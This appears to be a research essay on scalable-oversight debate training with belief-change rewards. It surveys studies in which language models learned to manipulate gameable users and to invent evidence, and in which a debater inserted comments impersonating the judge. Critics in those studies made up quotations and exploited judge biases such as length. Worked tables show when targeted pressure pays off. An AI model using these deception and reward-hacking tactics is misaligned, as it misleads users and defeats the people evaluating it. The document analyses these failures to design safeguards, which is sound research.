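Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when training rewards a model for pleasing its users. In one setting, a language model played users who told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling or smoking, and it rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to imitate its highest-rated conversations and avoid its lowest-rated ones.

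Some of the simulated users were "gameable," meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. They gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their habit. The chatbot could read a short description of each user. These descriptions suggested that the gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot's advice and that the others made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original, probably because they seldom contain the cues that trigger the harmful behavior.

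The researchers found this hard to prevent. Adding ordinary safety training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in a booking task, the chatbot stopped telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking them out of booking.

A debater rewarded for changing beliefs rather than winning approval still has an incentive to tailor its arguments to the judge, even though real people don't come with a written description of their character. Its reward is averaged over many judges, so if it can recognize one kind of judge, it can learn a separate way of arguing for that kind without losing reward from the others.

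### How much 5% of judges can contribute

Suppose 5% of judges are highly movable. The debater can make an honest case or apply pressure, such as playing on Ruth's worry about her staff. Ordinary judges dislike the pressure. The table shows the average shift in points out of 100.

| Strategy | Ordinary judges (95%) | Movable judges (5%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest case for everyone | 4 | 10 | 4.30 |
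| Pressure on everyone | 1 | 50 | 3.45 |
| Pressure on movable judges only | 4 | 50 | 6.30 |

The movable judges account for 0.5 points of the 4.3-point average (12%) when the debater makes the honest case, and 2.5 points of the 6.3-point average (40%) when the debater uses targeted pressure. The average rises by almost half, even though 19 out of 20 debates are unchanged. To get the same increase by making better arguments to the ordinary judges, the debater would have to move each of them by 6.1 points instead of 4.

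A debater that can't tell the judges apart has to treat them all the same way. There are 19 ordinary judges for each movable one, so pressure raises the debater's average reward only if the gain on a movable judge is more than 19 times the loss on an ordinary one. Here the loss is 3, so the gain would have to exceed 57. It is only 40, so honesty gets the higher average reward.

Even a rough cue is enough to reverse this. Suppose 80% of movable judges and 4% of ordinary judges write something that suggests they are movable. Applying pressure only to those judges gains 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 points among movable judges and loses 0.95 × 0.04 × 3 ≈ 0.1 points among ordinary judges. The average reward rises to about 5.8.

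Some training methods would give movable judges even more influence. Williams and colleagues used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to imitate. If a developer instead used the sixteenth of debates with the largest belief shifts, the movable 5% of judges could supply four-fifths of the examples.

Real belief changes can be about this uneven. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after each message from GPT-5 and sorted them into two groups. The beliefs of 44 people moved by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those of the other 40 moved by an average of 0.44. The second group, slightly less than half of the sample, accounted for 91% of the total movement.

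However, the researchers grouped people by how their attitudes moved, so nobody knows whether the same people would move as far on another topic. People in the second group also tended to receive more emotional messages, which may explain part of the difference. If how easily someone is persuaded depends mostly on the topic and the moment, a debater will have fewer stable cues to learn.

### Hiding the judge from the debater

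The simplest remedy is to withhold information about the judge from the debater. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually harder to exploit than users because the model knows nothing about the individual rater and can learn only what works on raters in general. Ruth would lose a little, because the debater couldn't work out the cost to a café until she mentioned owning one. The protection also weakens as soon as she writes anything, since her messages reveal who she is.

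Hiding the judge's identity from the model can also spread manipulation to everyone. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) tested this by training models to be empathetic toward a mixed population of users, some of whom were at fault in the situation they described. When the model could see the user's type, it learned to target some types, as in the earlier study. When it couldn't, it became more willing to endorse users in general, including those who explicitly asked for the opposite, even though it could still distinguish users who were at fault from those who weren't.

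A small change to the example above would have the same result. If pressure moved ordinary judges by 2 points instead of 1, pressure on everyone would earn an average of 4.4, slightly more than the honest case.

### Fixing the transcript first

A stricter remedy is for the debaters to finish before the developer draws the judges at random, so the debaters can't adapt to an individual judge. Many judges can also read the same transcript, which gives a more reliable estimate of its effect than one person's reaction.

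The drawback is that nobody answers Ruth's questions. A study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The fixed message therefore lost about 30% of the effect, probably in part because it was shorter. The loss might be smaller in a debate, where the opponent could raise Ruth's objection for her. A developer could reduce it further by collecting common objections from other people beforehand and requiring the debaters to address them.

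### Scoring by a varied panel

If the developer averages the shifts of a panel of judges, the reward becomes less noisy but the incentive doesn't change. The expected average shift for 20 randomly chosen judges is the same as the expected shift for one, so the movable 5% contribute as much to the expected reward as they would with a single judge.

Using the median shift would help. In the example, the median would be about 4 points for the honest case and 1 for pressure, no matter how far the movable judges shifted. But the median would also give no reward for good arguments that matter to only a few people. For example, an explanation of what happened to small restaurants might change Ruth's mind without moving the other 19 judges.

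A developer could instead divide the panel into groups, such as employers, low-paid workers and everyone else, and set the debater's reward to the smallest of the groups' average shifts. The debater then couldn't succeed by winning over one group and alienating another. It would also have less reason to start from premises that only one group accepts, but on a question of values those may be the only premises that could persuade anyone.

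Using a variety of judges doesn't protect against weaknesses they all share. In the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, prosecutors learned to invent evidence for both the neutral juror and the stubborn one, so a panel containing both would still have rewarded invented evidence.

Another option is to let Ruth ask the questions while other people, reading the exchange afterward, determine the reward. The debater would still have a reason to answer her point about layoffs, because readers would notice if it didn't. Flattering her would earn no reward unless it also swayed the readers. But her own change of mind would no longer count, so the debater would get no reward for clearing up a confusion that only she had.

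## Whether an opposing debater corrects the incentive

Wei and colleagues trained a prosecutor using a juror's belief as the reward, and nobody argued for the defense. A defense lawyer with the same evidence list could have told the juror that the list contained no confession or surveillance video. If the juror had believed the lawyer, inventing evidence would no longer have increased the prosecutor's reward.

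Debate training relies on an opposing debater for this kind of correction, and experiments in mathematics show that it can work. Models trained against a critic stayed accurate for longer than models trained without one. But the critics also learned to mislead the judge, and an opponent has fewer clear errors to point out on contested propositions.

### The argument in four premises

An opposing debater removes the incentive to use a flawed argument only if four things are true:

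1. The opponent can find the flaw.
2. The opponent can show it to the judge within the format of the debate.
3. The judge can recognize that the flaw is real.
4. Exposure costs the debater more than the flaw would have gained.

The flaw can be a false claim, a misleading one or an important omission.

The first three premises will each hold only some of the time. Suppose the opponent finds 80% of flaws, manages to show 70% of those it finds, and convinces the judge about 70% of those it shows. The probability that it successfully exposes any given flaw is then p = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.39. If an unexposed flaw gains the debater g points of belief and an exposed one costs c points, including the flaw changes the expected reward by

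(1 − p)g − pc

With these numbers, the debater does better without the flaw only if it would lose at least 1.6 times as much from exposure as it would gain from an unexposed flaw. If the judge disregards an exposed claim, the loss from exposure, c, is zero, and the debater benefits from the flaw on average unless the opponent exposes it every time.

### Finding the flaw

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic is useful. A strong model proposed solutions to programming problems or grid puzzles, and a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct. None of the models was trained for this.

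The researchers tried five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In three of them, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with having the proposer defend its solution alone. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two, which were the pairings where it was no better, or barely better, than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic has little to add if it can't evaluate solutions better than the judge can.

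A critic may also have abilities that ordinary debate training doesn't bring out. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic, Bob, stopped improving fairly early in training. When they instead trained Bob with the known answers to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately.

In a debate on the minimum wage, the opponent would usually be a copy of the same model. If one debater has read about the job losses in town B, the other probably has too, and can tell the judge about them if the first leaves them out. A copy is less likely to catch the invented study of town C, because it may make the same mistake. In the courtroom experiment, models became worse at recognizing their own kind of fabrication as training went on. An opponent that could search for the study would be a better check than one relying on the same memory as the first debater.

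### Showing it to the judge

A debater can make a false claim in one sentence, but refuting it may take several. Suppose each debater has 150 words, a claim takes 15 and a refutation takes 45. One side can make ten claims, and the other can refute three of them. Shortening both speeches reduces the number of claims, but a refutation still takes three times as many words as a claim. The opponent might gain more by ignoring the ten claims and making ten of its own.

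Speaking order also matters. In some of the debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the second speaker in each round could read what the first had just written. The second speaker won far more than half of these debates in five of the six pairings of models. It had an extra chance to attack, and its final statement went unanswered. Having both debaters write simultaneously removes this advantage, but then neither side's final statement gets a reply.

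The argument that an opposing debater corrects the incentive assumes that replies matter, but two studies found that they contributed little. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the critic's opening message produced all of the improvement. Further exchanges left 94% to 99% of the judge's verdicts unchanged.

Arnesen and colleagues separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of refutation. Their judge, a language model, answered questions about a story but could read only the passages of it that the debaters quoted. It was right 68% of the time after reading one advisor's case, 75% after reading opposing cases from two advisors who never saw each other's arguments, and 77% after a real debate. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a second case to compare with the first.

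Hearing both cases is a good remedy for selective omission, because the second debater will describe town B to support its own case. It helps less with fabrication, because a judge who reads two independent cases can see that they conflict but not which one contains the invented study.

### Recognizing the exposure

A judge who hears that a claim is false still has to decide whom to believe, and an opponent can make the judge less careful. Elasky and colleagues examined how their judges reached correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, the judges usually checked the solution themselves, with or without a critic. One of the other judges checked it in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it had started summarizing the disagreement as if it were testimony.

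People may be better judges than weak language models. Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two rival statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. By design, about half began with a false general belief about the subject. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. It didn't improve after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

The results for language models were inconsistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a model can't assume that debate will help the model in the same way.

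Human judges have weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding logical fallacies or anchoring the reader on an early claim. They rewrote the correct side as often as the incorrect one.

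Judges' verdicts shifted toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four styles were similar, though none was statistically significant by itself. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so an arbitrary change of style would probably shift verdicts less.

The experiment doesn't fully test the corrective argument, because the opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent had no chance to say that an argument was fallacious or that the jargon meant nothing. The experiment shows that people don't reliably discount these styles unprompted, but they might after a warning.

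### What debaters learn when they train to win

The fourth premise depends on how harshly the judge penalizes a debater who has been exposed. None of these experiments measured that penalty directly, but training gives an indirect indication of it. If the penalty is large, debaters who train to win should become more careful with evidence.

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to debate against itself, and rewarded each speech according to the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side. The judge had no reason to favor either answer at the start, so the reward was close to the signed change in the judge's belief. They also tried rewarding the logarithm or the log-odds of that confidence, but the resulting debaters narrowly lost to those trained on the confidence itself.

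Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training an advisor to persuade the same judge without an opponent had no clear effect on accuracy. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The lone advisor quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge much better than the advisor's did, which suggests that the debaters learned fewer tricks specific to the first judge.

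The judge in these debates could rely on verified quotations, which was an important safeguard. A debate about the minimum wage has no single text to quote from, and an invented study looks much like a real one.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, tried a different kind of training on similar questions. Their method, DebateQD, improves a debater's instructions without changing the model. It began with 35 instructions in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal, flattery and deception. The deception family included "You lie" and "You invent data." In each of 20 generations, debaters using these instructions competed in a tournament, and a language model replaced the weaker half of each family with variations on the stronger half.

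One version of the tournament selected instructions that won debates, while the other selected pairs of instructions that together helped the judge find the right answer. In 83% of the conditions, accuracy dropped less between the training questions and new ones when instructions were selected for winning. The largest difference was 13.94%. Accuracy on the new questions was also often as good or better. However, some conditions had as few as three training questions, which makes it easy to select instructions that happen to suit those questions. With 100 questions and a medium-sized model, selecting for the truth had a slight advantage.

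In the run the researchers show in detail, rationality improved fastest at first, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. An instruction to deceive doesn't guarantee a deceptive speech, but debaters given such instructions could evidently still win against opponents who had read the same story. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not train on persuasion alone, because it can encourage deception.

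### A critic in mathematics training

The best evidence that an opponent can limit reward hacking comes from the experiment Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice and Bob, and the weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. The table shows Alice's highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
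|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the answers. Alice's peak accuracy was only two points higher with the critic, but it stayed near that peak instead of falling as training continued, as it did without a critic. This stability matters more than the two-point gain for tasks without an answer key, because a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

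Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob as the critic, Alice didn't develop these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob had to keep learning for this to work, since a fixed critic did no better than none in preliminary runs.

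Bob also learned tricks. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because his reward depended on Alice losing.

In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate because the judge favored length, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues report that even under a limit, Bob used bold type and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

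The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Bob then routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution, and these easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge, where a reply had made no difference. Replies may therefore matter most when the judge can't check the work, as is often true of a person judging an expert dispute.

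Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only Alice's first answer once training is over. They compare the critic, Bob, to a defense attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to a belief-shift reward with assigned sides. Alice chooses her answer, so training can make it more accurate, but if a debater is assigned to support a higher minimum wage, training can only change how it argues.

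### Better solutions and worse judging

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a smaller model and easier problems. Solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to attack them in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were right. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with two critiques, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then condemn it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in this experiment could solve most of the problems before training.

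The solutions were able to improve while the judge got worse because the proposer only needs correct solutions to be rewarded more often than incorrect ones. If an unfair critic persuades the judge to accept just 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, a correct solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded. Training on the judge's verdicts therefore favors correct solutions, even though the verdicts are inaccurate.

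A belief-shift reward could benefit from the same effect if honest arguments held up better against unfair attacks than dishonest ones. In mathematics, the judge can recheck a correct step after an opponent attacks it unfairly. But an honest account of the minimum wage includes uncertain estimates and exceptions that an unfair critic can attack, so a debater could learn that being candid loses debates.

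### Less movement, more of it toward the truth

The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues provides the closest human evidence on how an opponent affects belief change. Both debaters had reference sources, and judges could question them between rounds. The table shows how often judges switched their answer between true and false, and how often their answer and confidence, taken together, moved toward the truth.

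| Judges | Setting | Switched answer | Moved toward the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 34.8% | 50.2% |
| Skeptical | Debate | 28.2% | 60.2% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 38.3% | 47.1% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 24.1% | 58.6% |

Fewer judges changed their answer when an opponent was present, but more of those who did moved in the right direction. Among mainstream judges, 22.9% went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in consultancy, compared with 8.6% in debate.

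A developer who counted switched answers would conclude that consultancy worked better. The signed shift would have been a more useful signal in the debates, because judges moved toward the truth on average. The debater on the true side would have earned a positive average reward, and its opponent a negative one of the same size.

A lone advisor would have had a much weaker incentive than a debater to argue for the truth. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 74.7% of the time when an advisor argued for the correct one, while judges who started with the correct answer switched 50.7% of the time when an advisor argued for the wrong one. With a bonus for each switch, arguing for the wrong answer would have paid about two-thirds as much as arguing for the correct one.

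About four in ten debates failed to move the judge toward the truth. Random failures would average out over many debates, so training would still favor the true side. But if the failures followed a pattern, such as judges trusting whichever debater cited more studies, training could teach debaters to exploit it. The study can't show which is the case because its debaters were ordinary GPT-4o. Rahman and colleagues also tested human judges only on COVID-19 claims, and used only language models to judge claims about climate change.

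The last column of the table would be missing for the minimum-wage claim. A developer would see only that people changed their minds less often when they heard both sides, which could mean that the opponent was preventing errors or keeping people from learning.

### Whether insincerity is a handicap

On questions of value, neither debater knows the right answer, so the argument that an opponent corrects the incentive needs a different basis. One possibility is that a debater argues less well for a position it doesn't hold. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested this by having four language models debate moral dilemmas and opinion questions, with a fifth as judge. All four did better when they defended the position that matched their beliefs, which the researchers had measured beforehand.

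The researchers then asked another model to compare arguments by the same debater for and against its own belief, without telling it which was which. The model rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. Apparently, the debaters' arguments for their own beliefs were worse but won more often.

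One explanation is that the debaters and the judge had similar opinions. When a dilemma set a promise against the law, all four debaters consistently put the law first, and the judge may have done so too. The judge was told to be objective, but in simultaneous debates it chose the same side of a given dilemma about 85% of the time, largely regardless of who was arguing. A debater defending its own belief may have won because the judge already agreed. If so, a debater arguing against the promise claim would have had an advantage unrelated to sincerity.

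The researchers suggest instead that lying takes effort and leads to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they are unsure whether this applies to language models.

Before some debates, models could choose a side after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with theirs. They also often switched to the judge's side. Expecting an opponent made the Claude and Gemini models less likely to switch, but it made the two GPT models more likely to.

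### What an opponent can expose without an answer key

All four premises can hold for the mask claim. An opponent can cite a measurement, and the judge can look it up. Much of this also applies to the minimum-wage claim, where an opponent can show that an employment figure is invented or that the debater left out town B. Once the only remaining question is how to weigh higher pay against lost jobs, the opponent can make sure the judge considers both, but has no error left to expose.

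For the promise claim, an opponent can correct a misstatement of the law or test the debater's principle on another case. If the debater says that promises always outweigh the law, the opponent can ask about a promise to hide a violent friend from the police. A judge who thinks that promise should be broken can see, without knowing the answer to the original question, that the principle is too strong. But the judge still has to choose between giving up the principle and changing their mind about that promise.

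Kenton and colleagues caution that models may have much more trouble distinguishing sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones when there is no objective answer. For such tasks, they suggest training with a small judge and using a more powerful judge to monitor progress. On a contested proposition, the more powerful judge could detect fabricated evidence, but its verdict would be another opinion.

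### Habits that both debaters share

A zero-sum reward measures how well each debater does relative to the other, so it can't discourage a habit that helps both equally. Suppose emotional pressure moves the judge 6 points toward whoever applies it. The table shows Alice's reward, then Bob's, when their arguments are otherwise evenly matched.

| | Bob argues honestly | Bob applies pressure |
|---|---|---|
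| Alice argues honestly | 0, 0 | −6, +6 |
| Alice applies pressure | +6, −6 | 0, 0 |

Alice earns 6 more points by applying pressure, whatever Bob does, and the same is true of Bob. Training therefore teaches both to apply pressure. Their rewards then return to zero, but either would lose 6 points by stopping alone.

Bob could tell the judge that Alice is applying pressure. This would deter her if the judge penalized her enough, but Bob can make the complaint and keep applying pressure himself. Fabrication is easier to deter because the judge may be able to confirm that a study doesn't exist. An opponent can't refute length, emphasis or emotional tone, because they aren't claims. In the mathematics experiment with the weakened judge, Bob used capitals and bold type. When Alice got the chance to reply, she did the same and added accusations against him.

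A word limit can break this pattern because neither debater has to shorten its speeches alone. But it restricts only length, and a developer would need to identify any other shared habit before restricting it.

When a model debates itself, the two rewards always sum to zero, so their average stays the same whether the arguments get better or worse. Kenton and colleagues therefore measured progress by matching Alice and Bob against versions of each other from earlier and later in training. This can show that a debater has become harder to beat, but not whether it did so by using better evidence or better tricks.

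Suppose a judge's belief in the minimum-wage claim starts at 50% and both debaters invent equally convincing studies. The judge ends at 50%, and each debater receives a reward of zero. They would have received the same reward if both had described real studies accurately and the judge had found the evidence evenly balanced.

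## Training judges and measuring their beliefs later

If the judge in that last debate had recognized the invented studies, neither debater would have gained by citing one. A developer could try to train judges to notice such fabrications, or leave the judges as they are and reward only belief changes that last. Either safeguard can fail by shrinking the reward for good and bad arguments alike, which leaves the debaters' incentives unchanged.

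### What a judge could learn

Judge training can mean at least four things. The table applies them to the minimum-wage claim.

| Skill | What the judge would do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Know roughly what past increases did to employment | Ask factual questions |
| Spotting tactics | Notice that a remark about caring employers contains no evidence | Mix sound arguments with manipulative ones |
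| Discounting one-sided evidence | Expect a debater assigned to support the claim to leave out town B | Compare the judge's view after one case with their view after both |
| Calibration | Say 70% only about claims that prove true 70% of the time | Compare stated probabilities with known answers |

A careless test can fail to distinguish these from being hard to persuade. Suppose two judges, Nora and Paul, take different courses, and each assesses 100 true and 100 false claims before and after.

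| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges before training | 80 | 40 | 70% |
| Nora after training | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Paul after training | 60 | 20 | 70% |

Nora has learned to tell true claims from false ones, while Paul has become more suspicious of everything. If the test had included only false claims, the two courses would have looked equally good. On a test with 50 true claims and 150 false ones, Paul's score would even have risen, from 65% to 75%.

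Signal detection theory separates the two changes. It measures discrimination as d′ = z(T) − z(F), where T and F are the shares of true and false claims the judge accepts and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Both judges start with a d′ of 1.09. Nora's rises to 1.68, while Paul's doesn't change.

Training like Paul's barely changes which arguments a belief-shift reward favors. If his beliefs now move only a fifth as far in response to any argument, a lie that used to earn 10 points earns 2 and an honest argument that used to earn 8 earns 1.6, so the lie still earns more. The training algorithm GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts, so shrinking them all by the same factor has no effect, except that random noise in the ratings matters more.

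When a proposition is contested, a developer can't count how many verdicts are true or false, but can plant flaws in the debate to test judges. For example, judges could read two versions of the same debate on the minimum wage, one citing a real study and the other an invented one. A discerning judge's view would change less after reading the version with the invented study.

### The search for good judges

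Researchers took an interest in judges before any AI system could hold a serious debate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed using people as the debaters, to find out in advance whether human judges were good enough. They expected debate to amplify a judge's good and bad tendencies, because debaters have a reason to point out a bias if the judge will correct it, and to confirm it if the judge likes having it confirmed. Debate might therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability, though they offered this only as an intuition.

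Irving and Askell were encouraged by research on forecasting and suggested looking for "superjudges" in a similar way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, year after year. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still measurable one to two years later. Researchers looking for superjudges would have to start with questions that have known answers, so the plan depends on whether skill at judging carries over to other subjects.

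Training can't fix every mistake a judge makes. In one of their informal trials, on a computer science question, a layperson sided with the lying debater after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding, so couldn't correct it. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions.

Michael and colleagues later ran experiments of this kind with 19 people, most of them experienced debaters, who both debated and judged. They paid judges by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard. A judge's score was the logarithm of the probability they had assigned to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. This is a proper scoring rule, so judges had a reason to report what they believed. Judges also learned the correct answer after each debate and could adjust their approach.

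These practised judges were right in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% when a single human advisor argued to them. The best two got all 36 of their debates right, but picking out the best judges afterward exaggerates their skill. The study had no comparison group of beginners, so it can't show how much the practice helped.

Further training could address the mistakes judges made. In a third of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could respond. A rule requiring one more round would prevent that. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. Judges were also overconfident. Even when they said they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

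Without being told to, judges usually ruled strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, much like the strict judge who rejects a whole case after one failed check. This was a good habit, but liars could exploit it, and at least one dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied.

### Knowledge, warnings and lessons

Knowing more about an issue seems to protect listeners only modestly. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures don't show how much either group changed their views overall, and well-informed listeners may differ in other ways. Still, they give little reason to think that a briefing on employment economics would be enough protection.

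A warning had a larger effect in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI model that usually argued against their initial view. Some first read a few sentences warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. The warning reduced attitude change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Telling people which side the AI would take, in addition to the warning, made no clear difference.

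The large reduction suggests that much of AI's usual effect comes from people failing to discount one-sided arguments. However, a warning that made everyone respond like Paul would also reduce attitude change. Orchinik and Rand didn't compare accurate arguments with misleading ones, and they call for research on whether warnings make people more discerning or just more skeptical. Debate judges already know that each debater has a side to defend, so a warning might affect them less.

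*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson. For about 15 minutes, one group acted as a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated sample answers and then picked the response that would earn the higher reward. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or steered them toward certain hotels.

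The lesson lowered a chatbot's odds of success by 42%, with a plausible range of 4% to 65%. If half of untrained people would have given in, about 37% of trained people would. No real money changed hands. The chatbots succeeded less often with both the charity appeal and the attempted swindle, so the lesson seems to have made people more resistant in general. It may also have helped them tell the two apart, because among those who agreed to pay, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the swindler than untrained ones did, but these groups were small. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted.

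### Teaching people to recognize tactics

In psychology, inoculation means teaching people about manipulation before they encounter it. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in accurate information by 0.20, so on average it produces more judges like Nora.

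Individual studies are less consistent. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* checked whether people became more likely to call any statement false, because earlier research had found that inoculation can have this effect. Training people to think about accuracy made them slightly better at recognizing false statements against climate action. It didn't help them judge true statements against it, or true or false statements in favor of it.

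The most relevant recent experiment measured discernment directly. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analyzed 214,646 fact-checked claims and sorted their persuasive strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and fear. They taught these strategies to some of the 749 American adults in the experiment and reminded them that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. Participants then rated how believable they found 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 7.

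The lesson widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could be chance. It widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.80, and barely changed it for claims on familiar ones. Belief in true claims didn't fall. These results are encouraging for debate, since judges will often face unfamiliar material, but the participants rated single short claims with nobody arguing back.

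The reminder may be essential, at least for simulated judges. When Guo and colleagues taught the strategies to Gemini 2.5 Flash without the reminder, the model trusted true claims less and became worse at telling them from false ones. With the reminder, it told them apart better than it had before the lesson. A developer who taught a judge model to look for manipulation and then tested it only on manipulative arguments would have missed the problem.

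### Debaters who keep training

The persuaders in these experiments didn't adapt to what their listeners had learned, but debaters in training would. Suppose judges learn to ask for the source of every employment figure. Debaters who invent figures start to lose, and training then favors debaters who invent the sources too, or who switch to true but misleading statements such as the one about job growth in town B. The judges have then learned to catch a tactic that the debaters no longer use. A judge might get a few hours of instruction, while the debaters practice against that judge's habits for thousands of debates.

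Model judges that never change show the same problem in mathematics. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to satisfy such judges, which accepted more and more answers while the models' accuracy stayed flat or fell. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less, so better judges are worth having even if they don't stop the exploitation.

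Using more judges can also help against random errors, though not against mistakes that most people make. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats judge training as part of designing a debate that can withstand both random and systematic mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that combining human judges by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, a larger gain than individual judges achieved. Their debaters hadn't trained against the panel, so they couldn't have learned its shared weaknesses.

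A developer could regularly retrain the judges on debates by the latest version of the debaters. Some of these debates would be about propositions like the mask claim, so that the judges could learn from their mistakes. Retraining models would be faster than retraining people, and models can be more accurate even before retraining. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, language models that imitated the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. But either kind of judge would practice only on questions that have answers, while the debaters would also learn how to persuade judges on questions that don't.

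### Rewarding what remains

Delayed measurement doesn't require the judge to notice anything during the debate. If b₂ is the judge's belief a month later, the debater's reward becomes b₂ − b₀ instead of b₁ − b₀. The hope is that the effects of pressure will fade by then and the effects of good reasons will last. Ruth, the café owner, might come to support a higher minimum wage because a debater has made her anxious about what her staff think, then change her mind back when she next does the payroll.

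Part of AI's persuasive effect lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

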